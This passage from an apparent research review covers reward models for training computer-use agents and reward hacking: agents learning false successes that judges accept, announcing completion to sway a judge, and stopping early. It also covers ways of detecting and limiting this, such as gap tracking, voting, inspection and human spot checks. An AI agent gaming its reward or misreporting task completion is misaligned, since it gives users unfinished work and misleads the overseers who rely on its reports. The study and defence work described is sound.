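Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are false successes that the reward model scores above every genuine success. Best-of-N delivers one of them whenever the sample contains any:

P(false success chosen) = 1 − 0.99^N

If a reward model has a 1% chance of badly overrating each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it badly overrates at least one is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. This chance grows with the number of attempts even though the reward model is no worse.

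More attempts also make a genuine success more likely. If a share *p* of attempts succeed and the reward model ranks them above all other failures, the chance of delivering one is 0.99^N − (0.99 − p)^N:

| Attempts | False success chosen | Genuine success chosen, p = 30% | Genuine success chosen, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 79% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 88% | 37% |
| 20 | 18% | 82% | 53% |
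| 100 | 63% | 37% | 36% |

Results peak at about ten attempts on the easier task but keep improving until about 35 on the harder one, because genuine successes are rare there. Developers can't see the peak from the reward, since the highest score in the sample never falls as more attempts are added.

The example assumes that every task is equally prone to false successes. If false successes occurred on only 5% of tasks, and made up 20% of the attempts at those tasks, best-of-100 would return a false success on only about 5% of all tasks. So 63% is the worst case for an average rate of 1%.

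Choosing at random among all the attempts that pass a threshold would limit how often a false success is selected, provided the threshold is sound. If the reward model in the example accepted only the genuine and false successes, a random choice on the easier task would be a false success about 3% of the time, however many attempts the agent made.

### The published curves over N

Few experiments vary the number of attempts, N, enough to show whether results peak. Chen and colleagues report only one limit for each environment. AgentRM tests trained trajectory rewards over the widest range of N, on PDDL, where only the explicit reward's choices kept improving up to 128 attempts. Xia and colleagues report that the prompted judge gained little, partly because long lists of attempts exceeded its input limit. The explicit reward's improvement is encouraging, but the test covers one kind of puzzle,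 and the reward was trained on environment scores rather than demonstrations.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that larger samples contained correct solutions more often in all four domains tested, but the models often failed to pick them. The same failure could explain the plateau that Koh and colleagues found at about seven attempts.

Selection worked better in *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a test of judges on stored attempts at 14 tasks. With the best judge, success rose from 22.9% with one attempt to 45.5% with ten. However, the test picks at random among the attempts the judge accepts, so its results can't show the decline that comes from always taking the highest score.

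## Training agents on the reward: effects on task success

Using a reward model to choose among attempts doesn't improve the agent, and every new task needs extra attempts. Reinforcement learning moves those attempts into training so that the agent can later succeed in one try, but it also trains the reward model's mistakes into the policy.

### The training loop

Each round starts with a task, which a person has written or a language model has proposed after seeing the software. The agent makes a group of G attempts at it, often eight, and the reward model gives each attempt a score R. GRPO, which Hu and colleagues identify as the dominant method for training such agents online, converts each score into an advantage:

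Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the changes small, it uses the ratio ρ, an action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent took it, and maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

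where clip holds ρ within the given range. With ε at 0.2, a good action gains nothing further in that update once it is 20% more likely than before.

Suppose an agent tries to buy the speakers eight times and the reward model gives each attempt 1 or 0:

| What happened | Advantage of an accepted attempt | Advantage of a rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes, both accepted | +1.73 | −0.58 |
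| Two successes and one false success, all accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Two successes, one accepted | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| No success, one false success accepted | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| No success, none accepted | None | 0 |

A false success has the strongest effect on a task that the agent can't yet do, because no real successes are rewarded alongside it. The choice of tasks matters, as the last row shows. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups. With correct verdicts, the agent learns nothing from those groups or from tasks it always completes.

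### WebRL and DigiRL

Two projects from 2024 established this way of training agents, though neither used GRPO. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter phone agent on web search and shopping tasks. The reward came from a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with a few human-labeled attempts as examples. The paper reports an average error of 2.8% against human judgement. Imitating human demonstrations gave a success rate of 17.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 67.2%. An earlier method that only imitates accepted attempts reached 57.8%, so usable verdicts seem to have mattered more than the algorithm.

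Bai and colleagues also found that an agent trained in the first days of June and then frozen gradually got worse between 7 and 11 June, as websites changed. Continued training prevented this, which requires a reward that still works on the changed pages.

In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained their own reward model on 12,200 trajectories labeled by checkers. Its inputs are the instruction, the past actions and the final page. They needed the model because GPT-4o kept generating new tasks from ones the agent had failed, and the new tasks had no checkers. A second network estimated the agent's chance of success on each new task, and the system kept tasks with estimates between 0.05 and 0.75.

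After eight rounds of training, Qi and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama agent completed 42.4% of 165 test tasks, up from 4.8%. Imitating human demonstrations alone raised success to 20.6%, and training with the reward model roughly doubled that. The reward model agreed with people on only 79.4% of 100 attempts, but that was accurate enough to produce this gain. However, they trained and tested the agent on the same five websites, and the reward model had learned from those sites too.

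### SEAgent in software without checkers

In SEAgent, Sun and colleagues used their Chrome-trained World State Model to train UI-TARS, an agent with 7 billion parameters, in five other applications. The World State Model first described each application's opening screen. A language model then used this description to write a guidebook and about 150 simple tasks. After each of three rounds, the language model expanded the guidebook and wrote harder tasks.

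SEAgent applies GRPO to single actions instead of whole attempts. The World State Model marks each step of an attempt as right or wrong. For each step marked right, the agent proposes eight actions on the same screen, and each earns a reward for matching the original action's type and details, such as the position of a click. A separate loss pushes the agent away from actions marked wrong. If the World State Model marks a bad click as right, all eight proposals are rewarded for matching that click.

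OSWorld's checkers measured the results, averaged over three runs:

| Application | UI-TARS at the start | Trained on this application | One agent trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 13.0% | 37.7% | 40.5% |
| GIMP | 23.1% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Impress | 4.3% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| VLC | 11.8% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Writer | 4.4% | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Mean | 11.3% | 32.2% | 34.5% |

For the last column, Sun and colleagues trained five specialists, then trained a new agent to imitate 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts, and finally applied reinforcement learning in all five applications. An agent trained with reinforcement learning in all five applications from the start reached 30.6%.

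The SEAgent paper also adapted the update methods of DigiRL and WebRL to the same agent, using the World State Model's success or failure labels for whole attempts. Both methods reached a 21.8% success rate with specialists, about 10 percentage points below SEAgent. The step labels probably explain part of this gap, but the methods also differ in how they estimate advantages.

An experiment on VS Code shows how much the reward matters:

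| Reward | Imitating approved steps | GRPO | GRPO, with a penalty for wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 10.1% | 11.6% | Not reported |
| World State Model | 23.2% | 34.8% | 37.7% |

The agent started at 13.0%, and its score fell slightly after training on the untrained judge's verdicts. The published percentages correspond to 23 test tasks, so both declines are smaller than one task, and the safer conclusion is that this training did not help. On professional and office software, only a quarter to a third of the attempts the untrained judge accepted were successes, a much smaller share than for the World State Model. The gain with the trained reward is between five and six tasks, which is too large to dismiss in the same way.

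### How SeekJudge learned to judge

Neither SEAgent nor WebRL shows whether training with a checker would have produced a better agent. Wan and colleagues tested this by training agents on the same tasks, some with OSWorld's checkers and others with SeekJudge.

To build SeekJudge's training data, a person first scored about 20 trajectories on the seven scales and classified every step. A coding agent then revised the prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, until the model's scores matched the human ones well. The agent also tuned a second prompt, which controls what evidence to look for, against descriptions that Codex had written for about 1,000 trajectories.

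With these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash judged 11,094 trajectories. Wan and colleagues recorded each component's inputs and outputs, which gave 45,416 training examples. They then trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reproduce the outputs, so one small model can do all four of SeekJudge's jobs.

During reinforcement learning, an attempt with N steps receives

R = S + (2/N) × (s₁ + … + s_N)

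where S is the score for the whole attempt, between 0 and 1. The step scores range from +0.15, for finishing part of the task, to −0.15, for a harmful error or a false claim of completion. The step term can therefore change the reward by at most 0.3. All steps of an attempt still share one advantage.

Judging can also slow the agent down. SeekJudge cut the added waiting time from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction by describing each step while the software carries out the next action.

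### SeekJudge against the checker

Wan and colleagues trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, separately in three parts of OSWorld: Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. They compared four rewards, including the existing judges CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table gives success on test tasks, measured by the checkers:

| Agent and software | Checker | CUAJudge | OS-Themis | SeekJudge |
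|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, Chrome | 12.8% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 16.2% |
| UI-TARS, Impress | 30.4% | 33.5% | 32.5% | 38.8% |
| UI-TARS, operating system | 25.6% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| UI-TARS, mean | 22.9% | 24.5% | 22.5% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, Chrome | 14.5% | 14.2% | 11.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, Impress | 49.3% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, operating system | 26.7% | 20.6% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
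| Qwen3-VL, mean | 30.2% | 25.1% | 25.6% | 31.6% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with the checker in five of the six combinations, by 3.3 points on average, even though the checker also set the test standard, which should have favoured agents trained on it. Repeated runs suggest a standard error of 1.15 points for the average. Based on the same runs, the 5.1-point advantage for UI-TARS is about three standard errors, but the 1.5-point advantage for Qwen3-VL could easily be due to chance.

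The standard error covers variation between training runs but not the choice of test tasks, of which there were only 58. Each part of OSWorld supplied 12 to 24 tasks for training and about as many for testing. Training lasted 75 steps, and the percentages average five tests taken during that time, so they reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how good they were at the end. SeekJudge led in all five tests, but the checker-trained agents were still improving steadily, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

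Wan and colleagues fitted SeekJudge's calibrator, the small statistical model that produces S, to about 1,000 attempts that the checkers had labeled. Untrained agents made these attempts in the same three parts of OSWorld. CUAJudge and OS-Themis received no such adjustment, so SeekJudge had an advantage in the comparison.

Wan and colleagues therefore repeated one experiment without this calibrator. They used a version fitted to three benchmarks of stored trajectories, which included no attempts by the agent in training. The results for UI-TARS on Impress also show what the step scores contribute:

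| Reward | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score and step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% |
| The same, without the calibrator | 30.2% | 36.5% |

SeekJudge still beat the checker by 6.1 points without the calibrator, which is good evidence that the calibrator doesn't explain the whole advantage, although one of the three benchmarks takes its labels from checkers. This comparison also covers only one agent and one application, the pairing where SeekJudge's lead was largest.

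Adding step scores to the continuous score raised test success by 5.2 points, but the combined score beat a plain yes-or-no score by only 2.9 points. Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own advantage, which lowered the UI-TARS average by 3.4 points and barely changed the Qwen3-VL average. On the operating-system tasks, UI-TARS fell by 10.0 points and Qwen3-VL rose by 10.3, but with only 12 of these tasks in the test set, each change amounts to little more than one task.

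### GSAR and the accuracy of the reward

A successful trajectory can also serve as a reference for judging other attempts. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the final screenshot of a successful attempt and has a model mark the parts of the screen that matter for the task. A prompted judge then compares the agent's current screen with this reference and also reads the agent's past actions. In the speakers example, the reference might be the order page with the product's name and quantity marked.

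This judge was right 91.5% of the time on more than 300 phone trajectories, averaged over four underlying models. Two prompted judges that work without the reference, DigiRL's and StepCritic, averaged 68.3% and 77.6%. DigiRL's judge had looked far more reliable on DigiRL's own tasks, so a low error rate on simple searches may be a poor guide to reliability on harder tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with GRPO on different rewards. StepCritic rarely rejected a success but accepted many failures. Its rewards were too high during training, and the resulting agents were weaker and less stable than those trained with GSAR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate rewards produce larger gains, which their experiment supports for rewards that accept too much. Strict reward models may also produce weaker agents. OS-Themis accepted fewer than half of the successes on AgentRewardBench,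 and agents trained on it did worse in most cases than those trained on SeekJudge.

On AndroidWorld, training with the checkers still raised task success more than training with GSAR. UI-TARS's success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with GSAR and to 32.8% with the checkers. The gap between the two rewards is three of the benchmark's 116 tasks. The agents had trained on 42 of these tasks, so the test partly measured how well they had learned familiar ones.

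GSAR's results on its own set of 86 tasks show no transfer to new tasks. Training on half of the tasks raised UI-TARS's success by 23.2 points on that half and by 8.1 points on the full set. That is about ten more tasks on the training half but only seven more overall, which implies that the agent lost about three of the tasks it had not trained on. The same calculation gives a loss of one task for the second agent, GUI-Owl. With so few tasks, these losses could be due to chance.

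Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single reference screen is also inherently limited, because some tasks have several valid end states and a deletion leaves nothing to mark.

### Why a learned reward might beat a checker

A perfect checker should be the best reward for the tasks it covers, but not necessarily for other tasks. UI-TARS agents trained with a checker did better on the training tasks than those trained with SeekJudge (46.6% against 38.9%), but worse on the test tasks. The most likely explanation is overfitting, since each training run made 4,800 attempts at 12 to 24 tasks, or at least 200 per task. A checker rewards any method that produces the right file or setting, including one that works only for that task. SeekJudge also rates the evidence of success and the wasted steps, so it may favour methods that work more widely.

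Slowing down learning on the training tasks isn't enough to do well on the test, though. CUAJudge and OS-Themis also slowed learning, but with Qwen3-VL their agents scored about five points lower on the test than the checker's agent.

Checker errors may also contribute. When a checker rejects a valid method, as OSWorld's sometimes do, GRPO makes the agent less likely to use that method, even though the checker on a test task might accept it. A judge that reads the instruction and the screens could accept the method on both tasks.

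Finally, a continuous score can rank eight failed attempts, whereas a yes-or-no checker gives them all the same reward and so provides no training signal. The ranking is useful if it is sound. But dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones, so scores of 0.10 and 0.14 can produce the same advantages as 0.1 and 0.9. Ranking failed attempts also can't be the main reason for the gain over the checker on Impress, since SeekJudge's yes-or-no verdicts beat the checker there by 5.5 points.

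Training on several hundred tasks would help separate these explanations. SeekJudge's advantage should shrink as the number of tasks grows if overfitting is the cause, but persist if checker errors are the cause.

### No reward from demonstrations and synthesized failures alone

None of the five systems used a reward learned only from demonstrations and synthesized failures:

| System | Where the reward's judgement came from |
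|---|---|
| DigiRL | A prompted judge with a few human-labeled examples |
| WebRL | Checker verdicts on 12,200 trajectories |
| SEAgent | GPT-4o's judgements, filtered by checkers |
| SeekJudge | Larger models guided by about 20 human-labeled trajectories, plus the calibrator |
| GSAR | A prompted judge with a reference screen from a success |

SeekJudge comes close in one respect, because about 6,500 of its training trajectories came from AgentNet's recordings of people. However, larger models scored these trajectories, and Wan and colleagues did not assume that the trajectories were successful.

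UI-Genie is the closest example. Xiao and colleagues trained its first reward model on 458,000 examples built from demonstrations, edited failures and sampled wrong actions. They used the reward to guide exploration and to choose finished attempts for the agent to imitate, but did not use GRPO. Over three rounds, the process added 2,208 trajectories to about 19,000 human ones, so most of the agent's training data still came from people. After the first round, the reward model was also trained on attempts it had judged itself.

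InversePRM did use its reward for reinforcement learning, without any outcome verdicts, but its negative examples were the agent's own attempts.

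## How agents exploit the reward, how it shows and what limits it

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common, whether or not it completes the task. If the reward model occasionally scores a failed attempt as a success, training makes such attempts more frequent, so an agent can learn to exploit the reward model without intending to.

### How a rare false success spreads

Suppose an agent buys the right speakers in 10% of its attempts, and the reward model accepts 85% of these purchases. In another 2% of attempts, the agent leaves the speakers in the basket, on a page that the reward model always misclassifies as an order confirmation. It rejects the other 88% of attempts. The reward model looks fairly reliable at this point, since 81% of the attempts it accepts are real purchases.

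Now let each round of training double the weight of an accepted attempt relative to a rejected one. Real purchases grow by a factor of 1.85 per round on average, because 15% of them miss the doubling. False successes grow by a factor of 2, and other failures don't grow. After *k* rounds, the proportions are

10 × 1.85ᵏ : 2 × 2ᵏ : 88

| Round | Real purchases | False successes | Other failures | Accepted by the reward model |
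|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 49% | 13% | 37% | 55% |
| 8 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 85% |
| 21 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 93% |
| 30 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 95% |

The agent's actual performance improves for eight rounds. The share of real purchases grows as long as the reward model accepts less than 85% of all attempts, because real purchases then score above average. Once the ordinary failures are nearly gone, real purchases score below average and their share starts to fall. The acceptance rate rises throughout, even after false successes overtake real purchases in round 21.

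False successes can overtake real ones only if the reward model accepts them more often. Making them rarer at the start mostly delays this. If they began at 0.2% of attempts instead of 2%, they would overtake in round 51. Recall, the share of real purchases that the reward model accepts, has a larger effect. With recall at only 70%, false successes would overtake in round 10. At 100%, they would never overtake, but would still end up as one attempt in six.

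In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) similarly analyse GRPO as natural selection among behaviours. They find that as long as the reward accepts a larger share of good attempts than of bad ones, wrong verdicts slow learning but do not prevent it. This prediction matched their experiments, in which they added artificial errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python.

The speaker example starts well inside that safe region, with 85% of good attempts accepted and 2.2% of bad ones. But the theory assumes that all bad attempts are equally likely to pass. In the example, the ordinary failures disappear while the undetectable ones remain, so the share of bad attempts accepted climbs past 85% by round 8. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the current direction. In their model, common behaviours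 also grow faster than rare ones, which would delay the spread of undetectable failures in the example but not prevent it.

Errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour do much less damage. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), wrongly accepting 10% of bad answers lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.4 to 46.8, and wrongly rejecting 10% of good ones lowered it to 47.8. Neither kind of error gave the model a particular behaviour to exploit.

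### Comparing the reward with an independent check

Exploitation shows up when two measurements of the same attempts move apart. Let J be the share that the reward model accepts and G the share that an independent check, such as an environment checker, accepts. If the reward model accepts a share *r* of the successes and *f* of the failures, then

J = rG + f(1 − G)

If *r* and *f* stay constant, J changes by (r − f) times the change in G, so it should rise more slowly than G. If J rises faster, the reward model's error rates have changed. In the speaker example, J rises by 75 points over the first eight rounds and G by 60, so this warning sign appears while the agent is still improving.

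Wan and colleagues tracked both measures while training Qwen3-VL agents for 75 steps with each of four rewards. OSWorld's checkers supplied G, and the table averages the results for Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks, in percentage points:

| Reward | Rise in J | Rise in G | Unconfirmed rise | J − G at the start | J − G at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
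| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The checker did not confirm five sixths of the apparent progress under CUAJudge. CUAJudge accepted fewer attempts than the checker at first and many more by the end, so at some point the two pass rates must have been equal. A developer who compared them only then would have found nothing wrong. The trend is therefore more informative than a single comparison. A gap at the start, like SeekJudge's 8.2 points, can simply reflect leniency.

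The unconfirmed rise measures exploitation only roughly. Checkers reject some valid work, so some of SeekJudge's 4.2 points may be real successes. But the curves are moving averages that lag about 20 steps behind, so they probably understate the changes. If error rates had stayed constant, J should have risen by less than G's 9.5 points, so the shift in SeekJudge's verdicts is larger than 4.2 points.

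OS-Themis has the smallest gap of the three judges, but its agents learned no more than CUAJudge's. A strict judge leaves agents little to exploit but also little to learn from, and one that rejected every attempt would show no exploitation at all. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts and makes eight per group. A judge that accepts 85% of successes and no failures rewards at least one attempt in 51% of the groups. If it accepts only 42% of successes, as OS-Themis did on AgentRewardBench, that share falls to 29%. GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which no attempt is rewarded.

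A judge's strictness can also hide a change in its verdicts. If OS-Themis had kept accepting 42% of successes and a constant share of failures, a 5-point rise in G would have raised J by at most 2.1 points, but J rose by 7.9. Either the agents learned to succeed in ways that the judge recognizes, or they learned to pass without succeeding, and we can't tell which from the pass rates. The rise in G therefore needs to be read alongside the gap.

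### What agents have learned to exploit

Choudhury documents a clear case of reward exploitation with AgentPRM. This companion method to InversePRM learns from the game's own success or failure signal. Using a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent reached 82% success in the household games. After 400 training steps, its success rate began to fall, eventually to 70%, while the learned reward on validation tasks kept rising.

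Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data. Disagreement among their scores could have warned of exploitation, but all the scores rose, apparently because the models shared the same flaw. The measurement concerns AgentPRM, not InversePRM, so it is only indirect evidence about rewards learned from demonstrations. But it shows that correct outcome labels don't prevent exploitation when the reward model has too few attempts to learn from.

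*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a general vision-language model as the only reward for a simulated robot arm learning to assemble a nut. The model often signalled success too early, in some cases as soon as the arm had picked up the object. The predicted reward climbed during training, but the arm never completed the task. The software equivalent would be rewarding an agent for putting the speakers in the basket before it has bought them.

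*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with desktop agents. Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, and the right response is to say so. Training UI-TARS with a prompted judge as the reward raised its success on the possible tasks from 11.3% to 15.8%. But judging from the published averages, it recognized only about 21 of the 30 impossible tasks after training, down from about 27. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge knew too little about the software to tell what was impossible, and that false acceptances made the agent overconfident.

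The same project measured how much an agent's declaration of success can influence a judge. Adding the agent's written responses to the screenshots raised the judge's recall from 61.7% to 74.5% but lowered its precision from 53.7% to 44.3%. Agents trained on those verdicts completed 24.0% of the test tasks, compared with 25.6% when the judge received only screenshots. Such a judge can reward an agent for announcing completion whether or not the work is done, and an agent that stops early and declares success also avoids the remaining steps.

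### Making the judge harder to fool

The simplest defence is to hide the agent's account of its work from the verifier, apart from any answer the user asked for. Cui and colleagues remove the agent's plans from the record and keep only a summary of what appeared on screen and what the agent did. This raised their verifier's F1 from 69.9 to 72.2 on attempts by UI-TARS but hardly changed it on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning probably contained fewer false claims.

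Yang and colleagues also query the judge four times and reward an attempt only if all four answers are positive. This raised precision from 53.7% to 61.5% but lowered recall from 61.7% to 51.1%. For every 100 real successes, the judge accepted 62 along with 53 failures when queried once, and 51 along with 32 failures when all four answers had to be positive. The trained agent's success rate rose from 25.6% to 27.2%, a small gain given that repeated tests of the same agents on the full benchmark varied by about a point and this test covered only three applications.

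Voting removes errors that vary from one answer to the next. A false success that passes half the time has only a 6% chance of passing all four independent votes, but one that always passes still gets through. In the speaker example, voting would make things worse. Requiring four independent votes would lower the acceptance of real purchases from 85% to 52%, and false successes would overtake real purchases in round 6 instead of round 21. Real judges mostly repeat their own verdicts, so they would lose less recall. Voting also quadruples the number of judge calls.

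Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, take another approach and correct the reward for the judge's known error rates. The usual correction replaces a verdict *v*, which is 0 or 1, with

(v − f) / (r − f)

This gives the right reward on average if *f* is the same for every failure. It can't remove a shortcut that always passes. It would also have no effect with GRPO, whose normalization cancels it, but Sumyk and Kosovan use proximal policy optimization.

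### Training against false successes

If developers know what a false success looks like, they can teach the judge to reject it. Gumbsch and colleagues do this with 3 to 20 demonstrations. They cut each one off at every step, which turns a single recording into many unfinished attempts and a few finished ones. A second model then rewrites the judge's instructions up to 100 times, keeping a new version if it scores better on

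share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

Because the weight is small, false acceptances lower the score far more than any other error. Instructions that reject everything therefore score 1.00, higher than the 0.99 for instructions that accept every success and 2% of the failures. Once the search finds instructions that reject everything, it rarely moves away from them, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat it from different starting points and keep the best result. They report better robot policies than with other prompted rewards, in simulation and on a real arm.

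The method needs a person to mark where each demonstration succeeds, and it covers only failures that resemble an unfinished demonstration. BabyAI's cut-short demonstrations showed that covering these failures is useful, but the method does not cover clicks that only appear to work.

Developers can also train the agent on impossible tasks, where claiming success is always wrong. Yang and colleagues included such tasks in ZeroGUI's training set. In a test on three applications, agents trained this way recognized 41.3% of the impossible tasks, compared with 22.1% for agents trained only on possible tasks. Success on the possible tasks didn't fall.

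### Inspecting the software after the attempt

Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, can check more than the recording. It first reads the final screen and the summary of actions. If these aren't enough to decide, it opens earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or operates the software itself. In the speaker example, it could open the shop's order page and find no order.

On human-labeled attempts by UI-TARS, VAGEN had a precision of 88.5% and a recall of 90.1%. A judge using ZeroGUI's method and the same underlying model had a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 79.4%. Inspection therefore improved both measures, whereas voting improved one but lowered the other.

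Better verdicts also improved the agent trained on them. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS with GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic tasks. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the reward, and to 30.5% with ProRe, an earlier verifier that also probes the software. VAGEN's gain is the strongest training result for any of the countermeasures, but final success rates don't show whether VAGEN prevented exploits or just made fewer ordinary mistakes.

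VAGEN took an average of 15 steps to judge each of UI-TARS's attempts. It read fewer images than the ZeroGUI judge (10.9 against 14.6) and wrote about a quarter more text, so model usage is a smaller burden than keeping each virtual machine running in its final state until the verifier finishes. With 16 attempts at each of 6,000 tasks, training requires about 96,000 inspections, or roughly 1.5 million steps at that rate.

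The verifier can also destroy evidence by changing a file or setting, and restoring the machine to a saved state is slow. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict the verifier to read-only actions when they want several verdicts on one attempt.

### Retraining the reward on current attempts

A fixed reward model gets worse at catching an agent's mistakes as those mistakes change. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared failed attempts by 12 agents with the errors in three training datasets. The errors in the datasets were mostly execution errors, such as invalid clicks, which are obvious at once. The agents more often misjudged their progress or planned badly, and some of these errors became visible only several steps later. Human demonstrations, including AgentNet's, therefore provide few examples of the failures that a reward model most needs to reject.

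Choudhury retrained AgentPRM's reward model in each round on 10,000 new attempts by the current agent. Success levelled off within each round as the agent began to exploit the reward, then rose again with the retrained model, reaching 88.1% after the third round. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of new rewards from that of additional training, but the run in which success fell to 70% suggests that more training on the old reward would not have produced the same gains.

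Retraining also becomes easier as an exploit spreads. In the speaker example, a random sample of 100 attempts contains about two false successes at the start and 26 after eight rounds. These attempts still need labels. AgentPRM gets its labels from the game. For tasks without a checker, labels must come from people or a stronger verifier, because a reward model that labels its own training data would mark the exploit as a success.

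### Limiting how far training can go

Many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting away from an earlier policy. With β as the strength of the penalty, *p* as a behaviour's original share and *a* as the rate at which the reward model accepts it, the best policy gives each behaviour a share proportional to

p × e^(a/β)

In the speaker example, the agent can reach only 20% real purchases with a strong penalty (β = 1) and 65% with a moderate one (β = 0.2). With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), real purchases end at 20% again, this time because false successes make up the other 80%.

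Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, though their β is on a different scale. They tried β values of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and agents trained with 0.1 did best on the test tasks. They attribute the poor results of weak penalties to overfitting the training tasks, so the experiment supports using a penalty but doesn't show that the penalty stopped an exploit.

A penalty does not always prevent exploitation, since the AgentPRM agent exploited its reward despite one. The quality of the judge seems to matter at least as much. Wan and colleagues used no penalty, yet the unconfirmed rise was only 4.2 points with SeekJudge, compared with 25.0 with CUAJudge.

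Early stopping limits the damage and takes almost no extra compute, but it requires an independent measure of success. Choudhury keeps the version of the agent that does best on validation games. Choosing by the learned reward would have favoured later versions, because that reward kept rising. In the speaker example, the best time to stop is round 8, but the acceptance rate doesn't reveal this. Even then, 26% of the agent's attempts are false successes, so early stopping doesn't remove an exploit that has already spread.

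### Spot checks by people

Where no checker exists, people have to supply G. In the speaker example, the share of accepted attempts that are real purchases falls from 81% at the start to 69% in round 8 and 45% in round 21. The drop to 69% is near the limit of what samples of 100 labeled attempts can detect, but the drop to 45% is clear. Labeling each sample takes about 78 hours at the 47 minutes per attempt that OSReward's annotators needed. Labeling can be quicker when a single page or file settles the outcome.

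People need to check samples of the judges' decisions throughout training, as well as before it. Bu and colleagues report that the three judges in their pipeline agreed with people about 90% of the time. This is good evidence for using them to select training data from existing agents, but it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on an agent trained to satisfy them. The people labeling the samples should open the order page or the saved file where they can.
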